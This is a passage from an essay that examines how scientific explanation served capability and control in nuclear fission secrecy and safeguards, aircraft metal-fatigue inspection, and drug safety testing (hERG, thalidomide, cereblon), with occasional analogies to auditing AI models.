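Physicists began withholding results a year later. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The result mattered because a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but their senior colleague George Pegram persuaded him to do so. Szilard also got Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

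In June 1940 the *Physical Review* nevertheless published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. The British government protested through its embassy, according to AIP's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before publishing them. The committee had no legal power, but the editors complied.

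### How much secrecy changed

Joliot's refusal probably did lead some programmes to start sooner. Weart connects the French paper of 22 April with warnings from scientists to the British and German governments. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office two days after it appeared. But *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) traces another of the German letters to a talk on fission at the University of Göttingen, so the paper did not prompt all of them. The Germans gained little from starting early, since they had still not achieved a self-sustaining reaction when the war ended. British scientists, who also started in 1939, later pressed the Americans to move faster.

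The usual example of successful secrecy is Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in graphite. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons for a reactor, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war. Reed likewise calls Bothe's conclusion an experimental error.

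Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make a strong case against this story. They used modern data to recalculate the wartime measurements of graphite's absorption cross-section, which measures how readily nuclei absorb neutrons. The cross-section is 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon. It was 7.7 for Bothe's graphite, mainly because the graphite contained boron, and 4.1 for the best American graphite. Bothe was right that the graphite he had was unsuitable, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

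German scientists also found out about the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle reported it within months of Bothe's test, and an Army review in February 1942 acknowledged the boron but judged purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. The Americans had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest wartime priority for their orders. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and needed its remaining coke for steel. Fermi's value of 3.0 was close to the truth only because his errors cancelled by chance.

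If the *Physical Review* had printed that value in 1940, German physicists might have looked for cleaner graphite a year earlier, but they would still have needed the coke. The case for secrecy is somewhat better for Britain and the Soviet Union, where Weart finds that scientists also neglected carbon, but the enemy Szilard feared was Germany.

Keeping an idea secret worked less well than keeping a number secret. According to Weart, by early 1940 groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had each concluded, without publishing it, that a reactor could work with a suitable moderator. Fermi and Emilio Segrè thought of plutonium in December 1940 without having seen Turner's withheld paper, so secrecy seems to have delayed that idea by months rather than years.

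### Keeping track of the material

Governments began to control nuclear materials before they had a use for them. A conference in Berlin in April 1939 recommended a ban on uranium exports, and in March 1940 the French secured all the heavy water available at the Norsk Hydro plant in Norway. After the war, controlling nuclear materials became a permanent problem because the spent fuel from civilian reactors contains plutonium.

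The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert such material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, rest partly on bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors use physics to measure nuclear material. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector can show how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235. Physicists can also use a reactor's power history to estimate how much plutonium its fuel should contain. But measurements have errors. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, inspectors cannot detect a loss of less than about 5 kg from its records alone, so they also use seals and cameras.

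Inspectors also need the right to enter the plant. For most countries that right comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired the bomb. Iraq did join, and its declared sites passed inspection, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors had adequate instruments but had not taken them to the buildings that housed the programme. The need for large, expensive plants to produce weapons material has probably held back more countries than ignorance of the physics.

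### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** Yes, by almost four years for the reactor and more than six for the bomb. Fermi's group had probably split uranium in the 1930s without knowing it, but they had no device that used the effect.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** They used it to work towards reactors and weapons, which is capability. Control of the reactor came at the same time, because an uncontrolled one would have been useless.
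3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Almost certainly not. Nobody would have stacked tonnes of purified graphite and uranium in the right pattern by trial and error. No single team was essential, though, since several reached the main results independently.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** A reactor needed absorbers, detectors and cautious design, all of which its builders could supply themselves. Control of weapons needed treaties, inspectors with a right of entry and limits on access to material. The IAEA came twelve years after the first bombs, and the treaty took effect twenty-five years after them.

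## Metal fatigue and aircraft inspection

Metal fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. A part that can carry a heavy steady load for decades may break under a much lighter one applied thousands of times. Each load makes a crack slightly longer, until the remaining metal is too weak and the part snaps. The higher the stress, the fewer loads this takes. Steel can bear stresses below a certain level indefinitely, but aluminium alloys generally have no such safe level, so an aluminium aircraft that flies for long enough will crack. Its safety then depends on people finding the cracks before a part breaks. Engineers could calculate how long that would take only once they had a theory of how cracks grow.

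### The Comet losses

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised twice as high as earlier airliners, and the air in its cabin pressed outwards with about 50% more force than usual. Each flight pressurized the cabin once and then released the pressure.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and engineers made many modifications, none of them aimed at fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet from Rome broke up near Naples, killing 21.

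The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research centre at Farnborough, then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and filled both with water. They pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of a flight, released the pressure, and repeated the cycle, bending the wings to imitate gusts. Like boiler inspectors, they used water because a cabin pressurised with air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

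The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more in the tank, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Strain gauges, which measure how much metal stretches, indicated a stress of about 300 megapascals (MPa) at the window's edge in normal flight. The alloy's breaking strength was about 450 MPa. De Havilland had calculated a stress of about 190 MPa by averaging over two or three inches of metal, which understated the peak at the edge.

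By itself, the tank test showed only that fatigue could destroy a Comet's cabin. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, far fewer than the tested aircraft's 3,060. Farnborough's engineers were not surprised, because the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine. Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the board that certified British aircraft, was less convinced that two would fail so early. The Elba wreckage was stronger evidence. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside an aerial window, and paint marks on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. There was almost no wreckage from the Naples aircraft, and Hansard (1955) reports that the minister told Parliament the court could give no positive answer about that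 crash.

De Havilland had tested for fatigue too. In 1953 a front section of the cabin survived about 18,000 pressurisations, and the company expected an aircraft to make only 10,000 flights. But it had earlier pressurised the same section to twice the working pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. Those corners then carried less stress and lasted longer than the corners of a Comet in service. The court considered this at least part of the reason the test section lasted so long. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules from 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

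Regulators could now ask how many pressurisations a new cabin survived. In *Pressure-cabin Fatigue*, Walker (1956) concluded that the fatigue life of such cabins could be more critical than previously thought. But when fatigue lives vary ninefold, inspectors can learn little about a particular aircraft from one test and have to measure the cracks in that aircraft.

### A law for crack growth

A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Farnborough, worked out in 1921 why glass breaks under far less stress than the bonds between its atoms should withstand. Glass contains tiny cracks. When a crack lengthens, the material around it relaxes and releases energy, but creating the new surfaces takes energy. Once growth releases more energy than it takes, the crack keeps spreading without added stress. A long crack therefore needs less stress to spread than a short one.

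Metal also stretches at the tip of a crack, which absorbs much more energy. George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, extended the theory to metals in the 1940s and 1950s. He showed that one quantity, the stress intensity K, describes how severely a crack loads the metal at its tip. For a crack through a wide plate,

K = σ√(πa)

where σ is the stress in the plate and *a* is half the crack's length. The plate breaks when K reaches the alloy's fracture toughness, which laboratories can measure.

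In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and his colleagues found that the same quantity predicts slow growth. If each load cycle changes the stress by Δσ, the crack grows in each cycle by

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

Here N is the number of cycles, and engineers find C and m by testing the alloy. Irwin's theory gave Paris a reason to use ΔK, but the power law is a curve fitted to measurements. It predicts crack growth without explaining what happens in the metal at the crack tip, so mechanistic understanding accounts for only part of this success.

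### How often to inspect

Suppose that m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹⁰, with *a* in metres and K in MPa√m, and that the stress rises from zero to 100 MPa once per flight. If the alloy's toughness is 28 MPa√m, the plate breaks when *a* reaches 25 mm, because 100 × √(π × 0.025) = 28. Suppose also that inspectors can find a crack once *a* reaches 1 mm. The law becomes

da/dN = 5.57 × 10⁻⁴ × a^1.5

and the number of flights between 1 mm and 25 mm is

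N = 2 × (1/√0.001 − 1/√0.025) / (5.57 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 91,000

| Flights since the crack became detectable | Crack size *a* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm |
| 30,000 | 1.8 mm |
| 60,000 | 4.5 mm |
| 80,000 | 11 mm |
| 90,000 | 23 mm |
| 91,000 | 25 mm, the plate breaks |

An inspection every 45,000 flights gives at least two chances to find the crack, even if it becomes detectable the day after an inspection. If each inspection misses one crack in ten, and the misses are independent, both will miss one crack in a hundred. An operator would still want a shorter interval, because the second inspection could come only about 1,000 flights before the plate breaks.

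The crack spends most of its life small, so being able to detect small cracks gives inspectors more time. If they could see nothing below 5 mm, they would have 28,000 flights instead of 91,000 to find the crack before it reached critical size. Doubling the critical size to 50 mm would add only 7% to the 91,000. Stress matters even more, because with m = 3, doubling the stress makes every crack grow eight times as fast.

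### From the F-111 to the rules of the 1970s

In the 1960s the US Air Force used a "safe life" approach, which tested an aircraft to four times its intended life and assumed that new parts had no flaws. On 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost a wing while pulling out of a practice bombing run in Nevada, and both crew members died. The aircraft had flown for 105 hours. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) traces the failure to a forging flaw in a steel wing fitting. A test aircraft without such a flaw lasted 40,000 hours. The F-111 was an extreme case of a common problem, since a study of 12 Air Force fleets found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at material or manufacturing flaws.

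The Air Force's 1974 rules assumed the opposite, an approach called damage tolerance. Designers had to assume that a crack 0.05 inches (1.3 mm) long already existed at the corner of a fastener hole, calculate how fast it would grow, and set inspections accordingly. Inspectors could not reliably find the tiny cracks that would break an F-111 fitting, so the Air Force loaded each aircraft heavily while it was cold. Steel is more brittle when cold and breaks at a smaller crack, so an aircraft that survived could contain only flaws below a known size.

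After the Comet losses, American airliner manufacturers had instead adopted "fail-safe" design, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. They proved their designs by driving blades into pressurised fuselages, because fracture mechanics, the theory that Griffith and Irwin founded, was not yet developed enough to use. Tiffany and colleagues think fail-safe design did more for airliner safety than any other change. They list about 40 cases in which it prevented a disaster, though 28 of them are wing cracks in one military aircraft type, the KC-135 tanker.

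Backup structure helps only if somebody notices that the first part has failed. The Air Force engineer John Lincoln drew this lesson from the loss of an F-4 fighter in 1973. Four years later a Dan-Air Boeing 707 lost half of its tailplane on the approach to Lusaka, Zambia, killing six people. A crack had grown for about 7,200 flights before it broke a main member, and the backup then held for about 100 more. Major checks took place every 630 flights, so the chance of one falling within those 100 was about one in six. Inspectors looking for the crack itself might have had as many as eleven chances to find it before the member broke.

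This accident and the crash of an Avro 748 in Argentina led the FAA to change its certification rule in 1978. The new rule required manufacturers of large airliners to analyse crack growth and base inspections on the results. Tiffany and colleagues complain that it accidentally dropped the explicit requirement for fail-safe design, which the analysis was meant to complement.

They also report that damage tolerance greatly reduced the Air Force's losses from structural failure. Tiffany helped investigate the F-111 and put the new approach into practice, so he is partly judging his own work. The report also gives no loss rates from before and after the change. However, when the Air Force began inspecting the wings of its T-38 trainers for cracks, more wings broke, and the lasting remedy was a redesigned wing with lower stresses and a tougher alloy.

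### Three conditions for a useful inspection

Inspection prevents a failure only if the failure has a measurable precursor, the precursor develops at a known rate, and inspectors are required to look for it. Auditors will need the same three things to catch dangerous behaviour in AI models before release.

Inspection can prevent a failure only if the precursor is detectable before the failure occurs. In the KC-135's wing, a crack could reach its critical size while still hidden under a fastener's head. The Air Force concluded that inspections could not protect the wing and replaced the lower skins.

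Inspectors use the rate to decide how often to come back. Boiler inspectors had no such figure, so their yearly test was a rule of thumb. A rate goes out of date when people use the machine differently. According to Lincoln, the Air Force's training command changed how it flew the T-38 without telling the engineers, so they left the inspection intervals unchanged. In 2002 a C-130A transport converted for firefighting lost its wings over California. Its manufacturer later estimated that aircraft used for firefighting need to be inspected 12 times as often as those used for military transport.

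Someone must also have a duty to inspect the aircraft and act on what they find. Repeated inspections that find nothing can make inspectors complacent, which Tiffany and colleagues call a growing concern for the Air Force.

### Lighter structures and longer lives

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report called for more research on cabins if engineers were to achieve "the lightest possible safe structure". A designer can use the law of crack growth to calculate how much more often a lighter structure needs inspection. In the example above, making the plate 17% thinner raises the stress by 20%. The critical crack length falls from 25 to 17 mm, and the growth period falls from 91,000 flights to 50,000. An airline could therefore fly the lighter plate if it inspected nearly twice as often.

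Boeing and the Air Force chose a stronger alloy for the KC-135's lower wing, which saved about 600 pounds per aircraft. Engineers did not yet understand toughness, so nobody knew in the early 1950s that this alloy would break from much smaller cracks.

Crack-growth calculations also keep existing aircraft in use. The Air Force first repeated the F-111's cold test every 1,500 flying hours, then extended the interval to 3,000 when it had better data on how the aircraft were used and how fast cracks grew. The same calculation that made the aircraft safer also improved capability, because the aircraft spent fewer days in the workshop.

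### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling out at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when the upper part of its forward fuselage tore off. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made 89,680 flights, more than the 75,000 Boeing had designed it for.

Glue and rivets held the overlapping skin panels together. Tiffany and colleagues explain that moisture had weakened the glue, so the rivets carried the whole load and cracks started at many neighbouring holes. The straps and frames designed to stop a single long crack could not stop one that ran through metal already full of small cracks.

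The interval calculation also fails here, because it follows only one crack. In the example above, the plate breaks when a crack reaches 50 mm from tip to tip. If rivet holes are 25 mm apart, cracks from three neighbouring holes can join into a 50 mm crack when each has grown only about 12 mm. The time left may then be much shorter than the law predicts.

Nobody carried out the inspections recommended for the joint, and accident investigators also criticised the FAA for not making them compulsory. The FAA afterwards set up an independent group on ageing aircraft. In 2006, eighteen years after the accident, the FAA proposed a compulsory limit on how long airlines could fly an aircraft before such widespread cracking set in.

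### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** Only in part. Engineers had studied fatigue for a century before the Comet flew, and Griffith's theory was 30 years old. But they had not applied this knowledge to pressurised cabins, and nobody could yet predict how fast a crack would grow.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** The Comet findings went into safer cabins and stricter tests, which is control, and also helped a redesigned Comet return to service. The Air Force's rules then turned crack-growth theory into inspection intervals, while designers could use the same formulas to save weight.
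3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Much of it would. Fail-safe design came from accidents and practical tests, before the theory was ready. But without a growth law, inspectors would have had to guess how often to look, and a wrong guess could have gone unnoticed until an aircraft broke up.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took instruments that could find small cracks, records of how each aircraft flew, and rules that obliged airlines to inspect. The civil rule came about 15 years after Paris's law, and only after two more fatal crashes.

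## Drug safety: heart-rhythm tests and thalidomide

Some drugs that cause fatal heart rhythms first lengthen an interval on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, so doctors have a warning. They had no such warning for thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of unborn children around 1960. Researchers explained how the first group of drugs disturbs the heart's rhythm within six years of the case that raised the alarm, but they took almost half a century to find thalidomide's main target.

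### How an allergy pill disturbed the heart

Terfenadine, an antihistamine launched in 1982, relieved allergies without making people drowsy. In 1989 doctors at a naval hospital in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised the first case of the drug causing torsade de pointes, a very fast heartbeat that can kill within minutes. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* calls the case a landmark, because doctors had mostly seen the rhythm in patients on heart drugs and didn't expect an allergy pill to cause it.

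At each heartbeat, sodium ions rush into the heart's muscle cells and make their interior electrically positive. Calcium ions then flow in and keep it positive for a fraction of a second. Finally, potassium ions flow out through channels in the cell membrane, which makes the interior negative again and prepares the cell for the next beat. One of these channels, hERG, carries much of the outward current. When a drug lodges in its pore, less potassium escapes and the cell takes longer to reset. The delay appears on the ECG as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of the main pumping chambers' electrical activity to the end of their recovery. A cell that resets too slowly may fire again too early and set off torsade.

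Terfenadine blocks hERG strongly, yet most people took it safely. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, the body normally turns most of the drug into fexofenadine, which works against allergies but doesn't block the channel. Ketoconazole (an antifungal drug), the antibiotic erythromycin and grapefruit juice all inhibit the enzyme responsible, so unchanged terfenadine builds up in the blood. In the simplest model, the share of channels that a drug blocks at concentration C is

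share blocked = C / (C + IC50)

where IC50 is the concentration that blocks half of them. Suppose a drug has an IC50 of 100 units and normally reaches 1 unit in the blood. It then blocks about 1% of the channels. If another medicine raises its concentration 30-fold, it blocks 30/130, or 23%.

### From a gene to a laboratory test

Physiologists could measure the potassium current that terfenadine reduced, but they didn't know which gene encoded the channel that carried it. They learned this from families with long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes the same deadly rhythm. *A molecular basis for cardiac arrhythmia* (Curran, Splawski and colleagues, 1995) traced one form of the disorder to mutations in the hERG gene. That same year, recordings from cells carrying the gene showed that its protein forms the channel for this current.

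Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues (2026) explain in *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* why so many unrelated drugs block the hERG channel. hERG lacks a short stretch of protein that narrows the entrance to related channels. Inside its pore, two amino acids are good contact points for many kinds of molecule, and a region of negative charge attracts positively charged drugs.

The gene also lets drug companies test a candidate drug cheaply, years before it reaches a patient. They put the gene into cultured cells, add the drug, and measure how much the potassium current falls. They then compare the IC50 with the concentration they expect in the blood. In the example above, the safety margin is 100 in ordinary use but only about 3 when the other medicine interferes.

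### The guidelines of 2005

In 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on testing rules, introduced two guidelines on this danger. S7B covers laboratory and animal tests, including the hERG test. E14 covers trials in people. Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, describe the "thorough QT study" that E14 made standard. Healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo, and a drug known to lengthen the QT interval, which proves that the study can detect a small effect. The new drug passes if

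average increase + 1.645 × standard error < 10 milliseconds

The standard error measures how uncertain the average is. A drug that lengthens the interval by 6 milliseconds passes if the standard error is 2, because the sum is 9.3, but fails if it is 3, because the sum is 10.9. Reducing the standard error from 3 to 2 would require 2.25 times as many volunteers. Failing normally leads to closer ECG monitoring in later trials, but does not bar a drug from sale.

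Iwan and colleagues count at least four drugs that companies withdrew because of torsade between 1997 and 2001: the antihistamines terfenadine and astemizole, the stomach drug cisapride and the antibiotic grepafloxacin. Companies had also withdrawn three drugs because of torsade between 1988 and 1991, none of which was ever sold in the United States. They withdrew no more drugs for this reason from 2005 to at least 2021. Seven withdrawals in 14 years is one every two years, so at the same rate there would have been about eight more between 2005 and 2021. If withdrawals were independent events, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

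Luck therefore can't explain the change, but the hERG test was only part of the cause. Doctors can measure a QT interval without knowing which channel a drug blocks, and regulators had issued a first document on such effects in 1997. E14 alone could have caught most of these drugs, but only after companies had spent years developing them. The laboratory test let companies discard risky molecules early, and Ji and colleagues observe that companies have become better at avoiding hERG blockers. A count of withdrawals also leaves out deaths from drugs that stayed on sale with a warning.

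### False alarms and fuller models

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Impact Story* page, companies have run about 450 thorough QT studies since 2005 at a cost of more than $1 billion, or over $2 million each. The loss of useful drugs may have cost more. Iwan and colleagues cite an early estimate that companies abandoned up to 60% of the new molecules that tested positive for hERG block. Some of these might have been safe, but nobody has formally investigated how many.

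Verapamil, a long-established heart drug, shows how the test goes wrong. It blocks hERG strongly but doesn't cause torsade, because it also blocks the calcium channel. The voltage V across a cell's membrane changes according to

dV/dt = −(I_Na + I_Ca + I_K + …) / capacitance

where each I is the current of one kind of ion, positive when charge flows out. Blocking hERG reduces the outward potassium current, which slows the return to a negative voltage. Blocking calcium reduces the inward current that opposes this return. The two effects can roughly cancel, and a test of one channel can't reveal that. Any cheap detector, including one that reads an AI model's activations, makes its users choose between missed dangers and false alarms.

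In 2013 regulators, companies and academics began the Comprehensive *In Vitro* Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to reduce the losses from that choice. Researchers measure a drug's effect on several channels, enter the results into a computer model of a heart cell built from equations like the one above, and check the model's prediction in heart cells grown from human stem cells. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, an account of the FDA's own research, presents CiPA as a response to methods that led companies to drop some drugs unnecessarily.

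Regulators have since made testing cheaper, but mostly by other means. Thorough QT studies fell from 75% of the QT reports that the FDA reviewed in 2016 to 41% in 2023. Ji and colleagues link this mainly to a rule that lets companies instead use ECGs from early trials, relating each person's QT interval to the drug's concentration in the blood. This concentration analysis also cut the typical number of volunteers in the remaining thorough studies by 35 to 67%. Laboratory and animal evidence supported 51 reviews between 2020 and 2024, but this evidence usually combines the old hERG test with an animal study rather than using CiPA's full model of the heart cell.

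Research on predicting these effects has also stayed narrow. Iwan and colleagues found that, of 155 studies published between 2001 and mid-2026 that predict channel block from a drug's structure, 137 modelled only hERG. They conclude that the lack of a legal requirement, rather than a technical obstacle, held the field back for years after CiPA began.

The channel's structure also helps in designing drugs. *Rehabilitating drug-induced long-QT promoters* describes computer-designed versions of cisapride meant to keep its effect on the stomach without blocking hERG. Better knowledge of hERG improved control first, and can now restore some of the capability lost to cautious control.

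### Thalidomide and a law without an explanation

Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe limb defects in newborns by noticing what the mothers had taken. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* cites more than 10,000 reported cases from over 46 countries. Most companies had withdrawn the drug by 1962.

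Americans largely escaped harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking the applicant for better evidence of its safety. The scandal still helped Congress pass the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object in time. The amendments required companies to wait for approval and to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Requiring that proof would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Requiring approval was more relevant, because the FDA could now routinely hold back a drug, as Kelsey had done through her repeated requests.

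Congress could act without knowing how thalidomide damaged embryos, because it knew that the drug did so and that existing checks had missed the danger elsewhere. But regulators who don't know how a drug causes harm have to require broad testing. Rats and mice largely resist thalidomide's effect on limbs, while rabbits don't, so a company that tested only rats could have missed it. Regulators came to expect studies of pregnant animals in two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit, to catch harm that one species might not show.

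A partial explanation of thalidomide's harm could have been worse than none. Thalidomide molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* describes research from 1979 that attributed the birth defects to only one of them. The body converts each form into the other, so selling only the supposedly safe form would not have prevented the defects, even though it would have looked like a remedy.

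### How thalidomide redirects protein disposal

Doctors soon found new uses for the drug, against a painful complication of leprosy and later against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In 2010 Hiroshi Handa's group in Japan identified its main target, a protein called cereblon. Thalidomide stunts the fins of zebrafish embryos and the wings of chick embryos, but these defects largely disappeared when the group gave the embryos a version of cereblon that thalidomide can't bind. This was a causal test, much like replacing a feature in an AI model and checking whether the answer changes.

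Cells dispose of unwanted proteins by tagging them with chains of a small protein, ubiquitin. A structure called the proteasome then cuts the tagged proteins into pieces. Enzymes called E3 ligases attach the tags, and cereblon is the part of one ligase that holds the protein to be tagged. Biologists at first presumed that thalidomide blocked this ligase's normal work, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* gives the same account. Later experiments showed that thalidomide redirects the ligase. The drug sits in a pocket on cereblon and changes cereblon's surface, so that it holds proteins it normally would not, and the cell destroys them.

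*Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) explains that close relatives of thalidomide fight myeloma by destroying two proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos. In an embryo, the same process can destroy SALL4, a protein that limbs need to develop. Researchers have also implicated other proteins in the birth defects, so the explanation of the harm is less settled. But both the benefit and the harm come from redirecting the cell's protein-disposal system, and they differ in which proteins the cell loses.

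### Drugs that destroy chosen proteins

Most drugs work by blocking the active part of a protein. A drug that sends the protein for disposal only has to bind to it somewhere, so chemists can target proteins that are hard to block. One such design, the PROTAC, is a molecule with one head that binds the target and another that binds a ligase, which then tags the target for disposal. Researchers had described this design in 2001 with a different ligase. Small, well-studied drugs that bind the ligase cereblon already existed, so researchers could use a thalidomide-like piece as the second head.

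The FDA (2026) approved the first PROTAC, vepdegestrant (sold as Veppanu), on 1 May 2026. It binds cereblon and destroys the oestrogen receptor, which drives many breast cancers. Among the 270 trial patients with a particular mutation, the cancer took a median of 5.0 months to progress on vepdegestrant and 2.1 months on the standard drug, fulvestrant. Too few patients had died for researchers to compare survival. Pinching (2026), in *Veppanu launch brings new option for advanced breast cancer*, gives a US price of $29,400 for 30 days.

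In August 2026 the FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval to iberdomide, a newer relative of thalidomide, as part of a combination treatment for myeloma. Doctors could find no trace of the cancer in 41% of patients on that combination, against 21% on the comparison treatment. Investors expect more such drugs. *Roche stakes $700M on Nurix’s protein-degrading drug* (Fidler, 2026) reports a deal worth up to $2.3 billion for a drug that destroys BTK, an enzyme that existing medicines only block.

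The FDA approved vepdegestrant for patients with advanced cancer even though the drug fails the heart-rhythm standard. According to its official label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), it lengthens the QT interval by 12 milliseconds on average, above E14's threshold of 10. Doctors must record an ECG first and may not start treatment if the corrected QT interval exceeds 470 milliseconds.

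### Who benefited from the late explanation

The record up to 2026 mostly supports the claim that the discovery of cereblon helped drug design more than safety. New cancer drugs depend on that discovery, but protection against birth defects has changed little. Iberdomide, one of these drugs, carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning about harm to the fetus, and patients can get it only through a restricted programme. The United States imposed a similar programme on thalidomide in 1998, twelve years before the discovery. In poorer countries that use thalidomide to treat leprosy, babies were still being born with defects caused by the drug after the discovery, because those countries did not reliably control who took it.

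Chemists found lenalidomide, a more effective relative of thalidomide, before they knew about cereblon's role. They altered the thalidomide molecule and tested the results, and the FDA approved lenalidomide in 2005. The discovery of cereblon's role later explained why the drug worked and helped chemists design new drugs more deliberately.

The discovery still has some value for safety, because chemists can now check in the laboratory whether a new cereblon drug destroys SALL4, and look for versions that don't. *Augmentation of Pectoral Fin Teratogenicity by Thalidomide in Human Cytochrome P450 3A-Expressing* cites a proposal that losing SALL4 causes the birth defects while losing Ikaros produces the drug's effects on the immune system. If that is right, a drug could keep the benefit without causing birth defects. But Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues wrote in 2020 that safe handling still required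 a better understanding of the adverse effects, and every approved relative of thalidomide has so far needed precautions for pregnancy.

Timing probably accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. When researchers identified hERG, regulators faced a new danger and had no cheap way to screen for it. By the time Handa's group found cereblon, doctors already knew how to prevent thalidomide's harm by keeping the drug away from pregnant women, so drug designers had the most to gain from the discovery.

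### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** No. Terfenadine had been on sale for 13 years when researchers identified hERG's role, and thalidomide was more than 50 years old when they found cereblon. For vepdegestrant the order was reversed, since its designers built it to use cereblon.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** Companies used hERG to screen out dangerous drugs, which is control. They used cereblon mainly to understand and design cancer drugs, which is capability.
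3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Regulators could have relied on ECGs alone, but companies would have found the danger later and at greater cost. The law of 1962 came without any mechanism. Chemists already had the idea of a two-headed degrader and could have used other ligases, though probably with slower progress.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took an agency with the power to refuse a drug, agreed tests and thresholds, and companies obliged to pay for them. Thalidomide also required control over who received the drug, which a laboratory test can't provide.

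## Genetic engineering and biological containment

Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without a theory of genes. By saving seed from the best plants, they turned a wild Mexican grass into maize. But breeders could only choose among variations that already existed in organisms able to cross with each other, so breeding could not have made a bacterium produce human insulin. Genetic engineering removed that limit. It grew out of research into how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. The interpretability company Goodfire compares its methods for training models to genetic engineering.

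### How bacteria cut up viral DNA

In 1952 Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani noticed that viruses grown in one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* infected another strain poorly. According to *Looking Back*, a history of enzymes, viruses that did grow in the second strain then infected it well but infected the first poorly. Mutation couldn't explain this, because one round of growth in the original strain reversed the change.

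*Type I restriction enzymes and their relatives* credits Werner Arber and Daisy Dussoix with finding the explanation in the early 1960s. A bacterial strain protects its own DNA by attaching small chemical marks to it, and cuts up DNA that lacks them. A virus that has grown in the strain carries the right marks and survives there, but a strain that uses different marks destroys it. Biologists named the cutting proteins restriction enzymes because they restrict which bacteria a virus can infect.

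The first restriction enzyme to be isolated, in 1968, recognised a specific DNA sequence but cut the DNA elsewhere, at no fixed point. In 1970 Hamilton Smith of Johns Hopkins University reported one that cut at the sequence itself. He had been studying how bacteria take up and recombine DNA when his student Kent Wilcox found that he couldn't recover the foreign DNA he had fed to the cells. Smith guessed that restriction was the cause. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* attributes this guess to luck, because Smith had presented a paper on restriction to colleagues a week before Wilcox joined him. But without Arber's explanation of restriction there would have been no such paper, and the missing DNA would probably have looked like a failed experiment.

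### From cutting to insulin

In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. DNA has four letters, so a given sequence of six occurs on average once in
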